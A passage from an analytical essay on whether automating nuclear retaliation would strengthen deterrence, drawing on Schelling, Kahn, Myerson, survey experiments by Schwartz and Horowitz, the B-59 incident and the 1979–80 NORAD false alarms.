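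Suppose that without a threat of retaliation, the chance of an attack is 20%, and that an attack would kill 50 million people. The expected toll is 10 million deaths. Suppose also that retaliation would kill another 50 million. If the threat reduces the chance of attack to 1%, the expected toll falls to 1 million, so making the threat looks justified. If the machine also has a 2% chance of launching by mistake, and the enemy answers a mistaken launch in full, the expected toll rises to 3 million, which is still far lower than with no threat.

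But a human leader's threat, even one the enemy doubted, might also have reduced the chance of attack to 1%. If it did, and people were less likely than the machine to launch by mistake, using the machine would make things worse. On this reasoning, a leader could justify the machine only if the human threat would have failed to deter the enemy, or if people made more mistakes than the machine.

### Taboo or habit?

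Deterrence also relies on people choosing not to fire. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and fear of retaliation can explain only part of that record. The United States fought a long war in Vietnam against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons, and lost without using its own.

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues that a moral norm developed among leaders, who came to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised country doesn't use, almost regardless of the military benefit. T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) makes the weaker claim that leaders keep up a custom of non-use largely because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a bad precedent. A leader following a tradition might still use nuclear weapons if the stakes were high enough, whereas one who felt a real taboo would hardly consider using them.

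The difference between a tradition of not using nuclear weapons and an absolute ban would matter to anyone programming a machine to decide whether to launch. A programmer could write the tradition in as a large penalty to weigh against the benefits of firing. An absolute ban would also be easy to write, but the machine then couldn't retaliate, so it wouldn't deter anybody. Human leaders somehow manage to regard nuclear use as unthinkable while keeping submarines at sea ready for it.

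Surveys suggest that ordinary people's restraint is weaker than either theory implies. In an experiment published in 2013 by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans read about a terrorist laboratory working on a nuclear bomb and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. Only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Military usefulness mattered much more than a taboo would allow, and worries about precedent did not hold people back much.

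Sagan and Valentino followed this in 2017 with a harsher scenario, in which the United States was fighting Iran and could avoid losing some 20,000 soldiers by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. More than half of the Americans they asked approved of an attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and approval barely changed when the number was raised to two million.

These people knew that nothing would happen when they ticked the box. Some evidence suggests that leaders may be more careful. In 2018, Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Their decisions were hypothetical too, but they spent hours or days on the games and had to face the consequences of each move.

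Restraint among experienced officials is probably real, but it can't be something that all humans have and machines lack. Much of the public seems ready to ignore the nuclear taboo, just as critics complain that language models do in simulated crises.

### What happened on submarine B-59

The most famous example of a human refusing to fire comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The submarine was extremely hot inside, had lost radio contact with Moscow, and carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual version of the story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. The political officer agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer also on board, refused and prevented a nuclear war.

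The evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests. The dramatic details come mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on B-59 and whose recollections were published forty years later. Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting that the crew would blast the Americans even if they all died. But he also said that Savitsky controlled his anger and decided to surface after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. He mentioned neither a vote nor a lone refusal. The captain of another submarine on the same mission doubted that Savitsky had ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo.

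In a 1997 account, Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on and guns firing. A captain could easily have taken that for an attack and dived to fight back.

The accounts conflict, but they all describe tired men under great pressure who could have misunderstood what was happening, and who didn't fire. It is less clear that one man's conscience prevented a nuclear war. If Orlov was right, human anger also caused much of the danger. A computer would not have lost its temper, but if it had been instructed to fire when it was under attack and out of contact, the explosions and the dead radio might have met both conditions.

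Writers often cite Arkhipov alongside Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile warning in 1983. Both men are examples of restraint that worked, but we should be careful about drawing conclusions from them because historians can only study crises that people survived.

### People misread each other

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied how governments misunderstand each other, argued that leaders tend to see a rival as more united and better organised than it is, while assuming that the rival can see the confusion on their own side. On the same day as the B-59 incident, a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Anyone in Washington who assumed that the Soviet government had complete control of its forces would have thought Nikita Khrushchev had decided to escalate.

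In *Between Peace and War* (1981), Richard Ned Lebow studied crises in which one state challenged another's important commitment in the hope that it would back down, often with little sign that it would. The challenging leaders were in trouble at home or abroad and needed a success, so they persuaded themselves that they would get one. Lebow later argued that Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 for similar reasons. It was unpopular and badly wanted the islands, so it convinced itself that Britain would not fight for them.

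Argentina's rulers had a great deal to lose, and they lost power soon afterwards, but their fear of losing it seems to have made them ignore the warning. This is hard to reconcile with the view that deterrence works because people are afraid of losing. Pauly and McDermott add that people who rise to high office are, if anything, more prone than others to narcissism and to overestimating how much they control.

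A machine has no career to save, but it could make the same mistake as the Argentine government if its programmers rewarded it for recovering the Falklands and trained it on reports by officers who wrote what their superiors wanted to hear.

### Would an unfeeling machine deter better?

In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), James Johnson argues that theories of deterrence built on human reasoning no longer apply once machines take part. He says deterrence requires that both sides be rational, that the target believe the defender is able and willing to act, and that the two understand each other's threats and reassurances.

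Johnson's best argument is that machines could misread signals. In a crisis, a government often wants to look ready to fight while also showing that it would rather not. For example, it might put its bombers on alert and privately offer talks. An AI system trained to seek tactical advantages could notice the bombers and miss the point of the offer. Johnson cites a RAND war game that suggested machines would be worse than people at understanding attempts to calm a crisis, though he calls its findings tentative.

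That is a serious problem, but part of deterrence theory still holds. If a program counts the destruction of cities as a loss, a credible threat to destroy them can still deter it. But a state can no longer predict a rival by imagining itself in the rival's place. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that when a state judges whether an adversary will fight, it assumes that human deliberation, forbearance and fear guide the adversary, and that an AI system can make this assumption false.

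Johnson also concedes, against his main claim, that an automated response might solve the retaliation problem, because nobody would have to find the will to retaliate after doing so had become pointless. He still expects greater automation to make crises more dangerous overall.

James McEvoy, a British Army major who helped to deploy AI on an operation in 2021, took the concession much further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article for the defence website Wavell Room. He argued that nuclear crises happen because each side bets that the other will back down, which a machine can't do. He thought that if a rival knew the machine would certainly strike once its conditions were met, but didn't know the conditions, it would keep well away from anything that might be a red line, and nobody would bother to bluff any more.

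McEvoy acknowledges the drawback that no one like Arkhipov could refuse to launch. But his argument has another weakness, because a rival that doesn't know where the line is can cross it by accident, and a machine that always responds will then start a war that neither side wanted. Secrecy also undermines assurance, since a government can hardly trust that good behaviour will keep it safe if nobody will tell it what counts as good behaviour. Publishing the conditions would fix this, but the rival would then know exactly how far it could go.

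### A machine that copies the policy exactly

Suppose a leader announces that if a nuclear weapon explodes on the country's territory, the country will destroy forty of the attacker's military bases one hour later. Engineers then build a machine that does exactly this, never malfunctions and always identifies the attacker correctly.

One morning a missile destroys a port and kills 30,000 people. Ten minutes later the rival country's president calls. She says that a submarine captain fired without permission and that his crew has arrested him. She offers to bring her other submarines to the surface and let inspectors on board.

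The machine fires on the hour, as promised. A human leader might instead believe her, or demand proof and postpone the strike until it arrived. They might also think about the towns around the forty bases and find that they couldn't go through with it.

The leader wrote the policy with a deliberate attack in mind and may never have thought about a rogue captain. The engineers could add an exception for unauthorised launches, but then a rival planning a deliberate attack would have a strong reason to blame it on a captain. A person can be fooled by that lie too, but can also ask questions, notice whether the other submarines are surfacing, and change their mind.

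The machine also removes the chance to bargain. A leader can normally offer to hold back missiles that haven't been fired, but here no leader can make that offer. Worse, the president on the telephone knows that she will lose forty bases in fifty minutes. If those bases hold missiles, her generals will want to launch them before the bases are destroyed. One captain's crime could lead to general nuclear war, even though both governments wanted to prevent it and the machine worked perfectly.

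Copying the announced policy would also prevent some harm. A furious leader might order an attack on four hundred targets, while the machine would stop at forty. But governments don't always mean what they announce. If the leader had been bluffing, the machine would have turned the bluff into a real plan to kill a great many people.

In return, the threat becomes more believable. Suppose the rival used to see a 60% chance that the leader would carry it out, and now sees a 100% chance. If any chance above 1% is enough to prevent a deliberate attack, the extra 40 percentage points would not make one less likely. They would help only if the rival wanted something so badly, or feared retaliation so little, that a 60% risk didn't deter it.

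The engineers could instead try to copy the leader's whole way of deciding, including the mercy and second thoughts. But if the copy held fire whenever the leader would have, the rival would again put the chance of retaliation at 60%. The machine's only advantage over the leader would then be that it might still work after an attack had killed the leader, and a deputy in a safe place could offer the same advantage.

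## Whether an automatic threat is more credible

A machine that never malfunctions can raise the chance of retaliation to 100%, but it improves deterrence only if the rival believes in it. The idea that a government can strengthen a threat by giving up the power to withdraw it is much older than AI. Schelling is its best-known author, and most current writing on automated launch starts from his work.

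### Burning the bridge

Schelling begins with an old military practice. An army stands with a river behind it, and the enemy keeps advancing because he expects the defenders to retreat across the bridge. If they burn the bridge, they give up the option to retreat, but the enemy may halt because he now has to decide whether to attack soldiers who can only fight. The Greek commander Xenophon did much the same when he drew up his men with their backs to a ravine.

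Schelling also borrows the legal idea of the "last clear chance", which holds a driver responsible for a collision if they could still have braked when the other driver no longer could. He argues that when two states both want to avoid a war, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves the other with the last chance to prevent it.

Governments have tried to make their response to an attack automatic, using soldiers and laws. The 12,000 Allied troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but if it had killed them, Washington could hardly have failed to respond. Under a 1949 Norwegian directive, officers were to mobilise against an invasion even without government orders, and to treat any order to stop as false. Some French writers wanted to put their country's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control.

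All these arrangements still depend on someone obeying, so the other side can hope that nobody will. Schelling thought the Soviet Union would always expect the Americans to reconsider and offer what his children called "one more chance". Automation seems to remove that hope. As Schwartz and Horowitz argue, a computer doesn't factor in the harm a nuclear war would do to its owner unless someone programs it to.

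### A game of Chicken

Strategists usually explain the logic with the game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and a driver who swerves alone loses face. Suppose the outcomes are worth these amounts, with A's result given before B's:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will go straight. If A swerves, its expected result is −p. If A goes straight, its expected result is

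(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p.

Swerving is better when −p > 1 − 101p, or p > 1/100. A should therefore swerve if it estimates more than a 1% chance that B won't.

In the course notes *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins points out that the game of chicken has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, which are outcomes where neither driver could do better by changing course alone. In one, A swerves and B goes straight, and in the other, B swerves and A goes straight. The payoffs don't determine which will happen. But if B tears out the steering wheel and throws it from the window while A is watching, A becomes certain that B will go straight and has to swerve, so B wins even though B is no braver than before.

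If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, each loses 100 and neither can correct the mistake. Suppose A must decide whether to throw out its wheel before it can see what B has done, and thinks there is a chance r that B's wheel is already gone. Throwing it out is worth 1 − 101r. Keeping it is worth −r, assuming that two drivers who both keep their wheels will both swerve. By the same calculation as before, A should commit only if it puts the chance that B has already committed below 1%. The drivers are still playing Chicken, but they now play it earlier, when each decides whether to give up control.

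It is dangerous for a government to switch on an automatic launch system in secret. If it does so on Monday and plans to announce it on Wednesday, a rival that switches on its own system on Tuesday will think it was first.

The 1% threshold also depends on A losing little by giving way. If A loses 81 instead of 1 by swerving alone, perhaps because it has to abandon an ally, it should swerve only if p is above 5%. If it loses 99, the threshold is 50%, and if giving way is as bad as the crash, even a missing steering wheel won't make A swerve. Automation therefore helps only in a limited range of cases. It adds nothing when a threat that humans might not carry out is already enough, and a target that would lose almost everything by yielding may fight even if the threat is automatic.

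### A threat that leaves something to chance

People often confuse this kind of commitment with another of Schelling's ideas, the "threat that leaves something to chance", which he described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). A committed government threatens that it will certainly act, whereas one that leaves something to chance threatens that war may follow and that even the government can't be entirely sure whether it will.

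Suppose that American forces go on alert whenever the Soviet Union puts pressure on Berlin, and that alerts make accidents and false alarms more likely. Soviet leaders might be certain that no president would choose a nuclear war over Berlin, and might still hold back because the crisis could lead to a war that nobody chose. If they went ahead and no war followed, they would have little reason to feel safer the next time. Schelling compared them to someone who has survived one turn at Russian roulette.

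He also imagined two people in a rowing boat. One threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, but the threat is hard to believe. If he starts rocking the boat, however, he creates a real danger that the other can end by rowing.

Schelling's ideal device for nuclear bargaining was a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel would spin once a day, with odds that the Russians knew, and one result would make the box start a total war. Nobody could stop it until the Russians had met the American demand. The box is fully automatic, but it works only if the chance of war on each spin is low. Suppose the Russians need two weeks to pull their troops out of a country. If the daily chance of war is 1%, the risk over those two weeks is about 13%. If it is 20%, the risk is about 96%, and the Russians would have little reason to leave because war would probably start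 before they finished withdrawing.

An ordinary deterrent threat doesn't have this problem, because it is supposed to be carried out only if the other side attacks. Schelling thought making such a threat too large was at worst unnecessary.

An automated launch system could work in both ways. If it were perfectly reliable, it would commit its owner by removing the option to back down. If it were unreliable, it would also leave something to chance, and its owner might benefit from the rival's fear of a malfunction. But such a risk deters only if the rival can reduce it by behaving well. If the machine is as likely to misfire in peacetime as during an invasion, the rival gains no safety from calling the invasion off.

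### What the target has to know and be able to do

Throwing out the steering wheel works in a game of chicken because the other driver sees it and still has room to turn. A nuclear state can't be sure that its rival will know about an automatic launch system or still have a chance to back down.

An automatic system can retaliate even if it is secret, but it can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows it exists. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet leader has installed a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when a rogue American commander sends out his bombers. A single explosion from a B-52 sets the machine off, as Ellsberg recalls in a text published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. Perimeter, too, couldn't deter anyone for as long as it stayed secret.

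The film also shows that a target may want to comply but be unable to. Schelling allowed for this in his own argument, writing that binding yourself to carry out a terrible threat would not be crazy if you could be sure that the other side understood the consequences and could control itself. Governments don't always control their own captains and pilots, and a machine that responds to a pilot's actions will carry out the threat even if the pilot's government didn't order them.

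The rival must also believe that the system is on and will stay on. If the owner can cancel a launch at the last minute, the rival may keep advancing in the hope that he will. Removing that option makes the threat as believable as it can be, but it also means that nobody can correct a mistake. Engineers can choose any level of human control between these extremes, but the easier they make it to stop a mistaken launch, the less credible the threat becomes.

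A rival that thinks it can disable the machine could try that instead of attacking or backing down. It might jam the sensors, cut a cable or hack the software, and it would want to act early, while the system was still easy to reach. This is a realistic temptation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer gave officers, officials and academics a way to hack an opponent's nuclear command system during a crisis, and many of the players used it.

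Finally, the target needs time to back down. Gandhi's followers could stop a train by lying on the tracks, but only if the driver saw them soon enough to brake. Suppose a government announces at noon that its computers will respond to any air attack, but the other side's jets took off at 11.50. The attacking side's commanders have to hear the announcement, believe it, get a decision from several capitals and reach the pilots before the first bomb falls.

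### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine excerpt from that book, describes an imaginary device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device.

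Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable, according to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of quotations from Kahn's books. The doomsday machine does very well on the first four, and it might pass the fifth if the programmers made no coding errors. It fails completely on control, and Kahn thought this ruled it out. Even the strongest deterrent might fail one day, and if this one fails, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

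Putting political leaders in charge of the trigger didn't satisfy him either. He doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions of dollars to give a few people the power of life and death over the whole world. He thought most leaders would rather make concessions to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy such a machine.

Kahn also described a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" for lesser offences. The United States would write a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do, and give the machine's computer enough information about world affairs to detect a violation. If it detected one, it would blow up the world. In theory the United States could then stop worrying about defence.

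In practice, he wrote, the Soviets would rush to build their own machine, and the two governments would race to publish their codes. The codes would almost certainly clash, since each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine, and with both machines automatic, neither government could back down. The race might not get that far, because many people would regard building such a machine as the most provoking thing an opponent could do short of attacking, and some would find it worse than an attack.

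Today's proposals are much more limited than Kahn's caricature. Lowther and McGiffin want a system that picks from a list of responses, and a system that fired one warhead by mistake would kill far fewer people than a doomsday machine. But two systems' codes can clash however small the attacks they threaten. Suppose a Russian system will fire if NATO aircraft attack Russian troops in Estonia, and a NATO system will fire if those troops are still there on Friday. Even if each system would fire only one warhead, the two could still start a nuclear war by the end of the week.

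Kahn expected neither superpower to build a doomsday machine, mainly because both were fairly satisfied with what they had. He was less confident about other countries. John Wohlstetter quotes Kahn's warning about a nation with advanced weapons that is "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". In 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz similarly suggested that a government losing a conventional war might automate its nuclear weapons to save itself.

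### When good behaviour doesn't keep you safe

Kahn noticed that people worried about accidents even with their own side's weapons. Offered a choice between an invulnerable system with a 1% risk of accidental war and an accident-proof system that a clever attack might defeat, most people chose the accident-proof one. A rival has at least as much reason to worry about accidents, since the weapons are aimed at it.

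The economist Roger Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, measures the deterrent value of a threat as the chance that the defender will punish an adversary that provokes it, minus the chance that it will punish one that doesn't. If both chances are 100%, the threat is completely credible but useless, because it gives the adversary no reason to avoid provoking the defender.

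An expected cost C of holding back, as noted earlier, raises the threshold for deterrence from G/(G + L) to (G + C)/(G + L). Here the cost comes from the risk of being struck anyway. If f is the chance of that, C equals fL, and deterrence holds when

p > (G + fL) / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 990, the threshold was 1% when f was zero. If f is 5%, the threshold rises to (10 + 49.5)/1000, or 5.95%. A half-percent chance of a mistaken launch each year would bring f to nearly 5% over ten years.

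A machine that was certain to retaliate would clear this higher threshold easily, but the calculation includes only two choices, attacking or holding back. Holding back now carries an expected loss of 49.5, almost five times what the rival hoped to gain by attacking, so the rival would accept a lot of expense and danger to escape this position. As f rises, sabotage and destroying the launchers in a first strike both become more attractive, even to a peaceful government that has nothing to gain from aggression (G = 0), because it faces the same risk.

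Myerson argues that strong countries have particular trouble convincing rivals of their restraint, because they can bear the consequences of using force unprovoked. Weak countries are naturally afraid to fight, so their rivals tend to doubt their threats instead. Letting a machine carry out a strong country's threat would add to its resolve, which it may already have plenty of, while giving its rivals another reason to doubt that they are safe.

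Myerson also warns that no finite number of words can describe exactly what a government wants to forbid, so an adversary will look for a way to do the damage without breaking the rule. Schelling saw the danger of being too vague. The Western powers were clearly committed to their own part of Berlin but much less clearly to the whole city, so when the Berlin Wall went up they could interpret their obligations as not requiring them to stop it by force. Myerson would state the general principle and rely on friendly or neutral countries to judge whether an adversary had respected it. This is possible when a president makes the decision, but a fixed trigger needs an exact rule written in advance, and that rule will contain any loopholes its authors failed to notice.

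### Three experiments about Estonia

There is no historical record of automated nuclear threats, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested a hypothetical threat on British citizens and Members of Parliament. They chose Britain partly because it should be hard to intimidate. It has its own nuclear weapons, is bound by treaty to help defend Estonia, and leads the NATO force stationed there.

Participants read about the 2030 invasion of Estonia mentioned earlier. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025 and Putin still ruled Russia. He publicly warned NATO not to attack his forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, either of which Russian radar and satellites could detect, but he made no explicit nuclear threat. After answering some questions, participants read a second version, in which he threatened that at the first sign of such an attack he would immediately launch at least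 one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe.

In one version of this explicit threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, the response was completely automated. Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if its sensors detected the missiles or aircraft, so "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". According to both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and the automated version included a statement that the system was on.

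In the first study, in September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz showed 800 citizens one of the two forms each. Making the threat explicit had a large effect whoever controlled the weapons. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

People who read that a computer would decide put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than people who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of the computer group strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the Putin group.

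The statement that a computer would have the final say is a strong one, since a real system might well include an override. For their second study, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement and the matching sentence about Putin, and recruited about 1,060 citizens. These participants also found the automated threat more credible. They seemed less willing to cross the line too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

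The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording on 117 MPs. Because there were so few participants, Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP both forms of the explicit threat, in random order. On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% under human control and 39.1% under automation. The estimated effect of 0.56 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet the same MPs were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

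| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under human control | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

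In their August 2026 account, which mentions over 1,000 citizens, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the public over 13 points more likely to expect nuclear use. That figure probably comes from the second study, since the first had 800 participants and found an increase of 12.3 points. The figure for MPs is 9 points in both accounts.

### Why MPs backed down without being convinced

The MPs' answers don't fit the argument about steering wheels very well. Automation is supposed to make people give way by convincing them that the other side will carry out its threat. More of the MPs wanted to give way when the threat was automated, but they were no more convinced that it would be carried out.

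Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations but tested neither. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. They may then have backed down to avoid the worst outcome, as in Pascal's wager. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

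The explanation from uncertainty works only if the MPs also dislike not knowing the odds, which is plausible because many people do. Someone who cares only about averages should treat a 40% chance of nuclear use the same as a risk that is equally likely to be 10% or 70%.

Schwartz and Horowitz also asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO respected the line, which is roughly f in the assurance formula. In the first study, automation raised that estimate by over 13 points, slightly more than it raised the estimated likelihood of punishment for crossing the line. By Myerson's subtraction, automating the threat therefore added no deterrent value.

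The same comparison helps explain why many MPs were willing to defy either threat. When the threat was under human control, they saw a 38.5% chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line and a 26.3% chance of a mistaken launch if it didn't. Holding back would therefore have reduced the risk by only about 12 percentage points, and it would have meant abandoning an ally. When the threat was automated, the gap was about 11 points.

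Automation made people more willing to back down, and in the first study perceived credibility accounted for somewhat more than a quarter of that effect, so other causes may have contributed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to give way. If so, the automated threat worked more like Schelling's rocking boat than his burnt bridge. Giving way for that reason would be sensible if it ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off, but nothing in the scenario guaranteed this.

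The 9 points should be treated with some caution because they amount to about ten or eleven people in a group of 117. Each MP also saw both explicit threats and could easily notice that the computer was the main difference between them. Participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite a large study that found little sign of this. MPs filling in a questionnaire are also not under the pressure of a real crisis, when the American president might be on the telephone and the Estonian prime minister might be asking where the aircraft are.

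Much of Putin's success in the scenario came from making the threat explicit, which requires no new machinery. Among the public, an explicit threat was considerably more effective than a vague one even with a human in charge. But explicit threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, and made them more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation didn't significantly increase those reactions, perhaps because they were already strong.

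Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the effects of automation "meaningful but modest", and they don't recommend that anyone build such a system.

### Bluffing about the machine

The experiments also removed one of the biggest obstacles to making an automated threat work, which is convincing the other side that the system exists. Participants read that the Russian system was on and that intelligence agencies had confirmed its existence, whereas a real government might have only Putin's word for it.

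A government would find it difficult to prove that its threat is automatic. Russia would be unlikely to show NATO the source code, since NATO might find a weakness in it. Leaders are also known to dislike giving up personal control, so any claim that they have done so is suspect. And if automated threats work, a government can try to get the benefit by announcing a machine without building it.

Something like this may have happened in 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, they would burn, and "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Harriman titled his article about the meeting "My Alarming Interview with Khrushchev", although Schelling, who tells the story, supposes that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could hit Washington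 at the time.

Kennedy made an automatic-sounding threat during the Cuban missile crisis. He announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring a full retaliatory response. This contradicted his administration's policy of matching the response to the provocation. Schelling couldn't tell whether Kennedy meant it, but thought that saying it must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely. Officials who heard the speech would have taken it as policy, which could have made them more likely to carry out the threat even if Kennedy was bluffing.

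A bluff about automation needs surprisingly little belief to work. Let b be the target's estimate of the chance that the machine exists and will fire, and h the chance that the leader would carry out the threat in person if there were no machine. The total chance of punishment is then

b + (1 − b)h.

If h is 0.5% and the target will give way above 1%, it should give way once b is just over 0.5%. If the target has more at stake and will give way only above 40%, and h is 30%, then b has to be above about 14%. A government with a reputation for recklessness might be able to raise b even that far with a speech and some suspicious-looking construction work.

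Schwartz and Horowitz also think that a claim to have automated launch can deter without being fully believed. They think it would be most convincing from a leader who is losing a war, and so has a reason to take the risk, or from an autocrat who distrusts his generals and might prefer a computer. Announcing the system publicly would also help, because it puts the leader's reputation at stake. Spies and intercepted messages could support the claim or expose it as false, and if a government were caught lying, people would be less likely to believe its next announcement.

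A state that only pretends to have an automatic launch system avoids the danger that a machine will fire by mistake, but a frightened rival can't tell that the system is fake. The rival may sabotage communications or prepare to strike first. It may also build a real automatic system in response. The bluffer would then be the only side still able to back down, and it might find that very hard after publicly claiming it couldn't.

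## False alarms and the missing human veto

A government that can still back down can also decide that its warning system is wrong. American and Soviet officers made that judgment several times during the Cold War, and opponents of automated launch rely heavily on these cases.

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to always fire when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that make one goal easier to meet tend to make the other harder. For example, a lock that needs a code from the capital stops a rogue captain from launching, but it also stops a loyal one if the capital has been destroyed.

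The Soviet Union tended to put preventing unauthorised launches ahead of being ready to launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the country stored its early warheads apart from its missiles. Later it kept armed missiles in their silos, but in peacetime they physically couldn't carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

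Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says the human chain of command has to both deliver a proper order and block an improper one. A machine could deliver proper orders more reliably, because people die, lose contact or refuse. But each person it replaces might also have stopped a mistake.

### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's computers were running test software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow reached the live display. Newspapers had reported instead that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

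In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. They received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. The display showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

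Brown wrote that an emergency conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says eight. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off. The president was not aboard.

Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Brown's version deserves more weight because he was writing a top secret memo to a president who could easily check it, although he had an obvious reason to be reassuring.

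He told Carter, too confidently, that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day, a radar's computer processed a simulated target as a real one, and on the second, an operator in Australia set a switch the wrong way. Staff recognised both errors immediately, partly because generals were supervising the tests.

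Lin argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the 1979 false alarm as a real attack, because a realistic training tape imitates every sensor. Brown's memo suggests otherwise for this incident, since the satellites and radars showed nothing. A program reading the sensors directly would have had good evidence that the attack was false, but any program relying on NORAD's processed output would have classified it as real.

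### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), write in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the duty officer then sent bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines, although NORAD reported no sign of a launch. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles.

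Soon the Pentagon's screen showed an attack too. At one point it listed 220 missiles as having already landed, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The alert lasted about half an hour.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own screens were clear because its data reached them by another route, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

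Engineers then added an automatic check to catch the fault. NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the cause, and on 6 June the error came back. The check failed to identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

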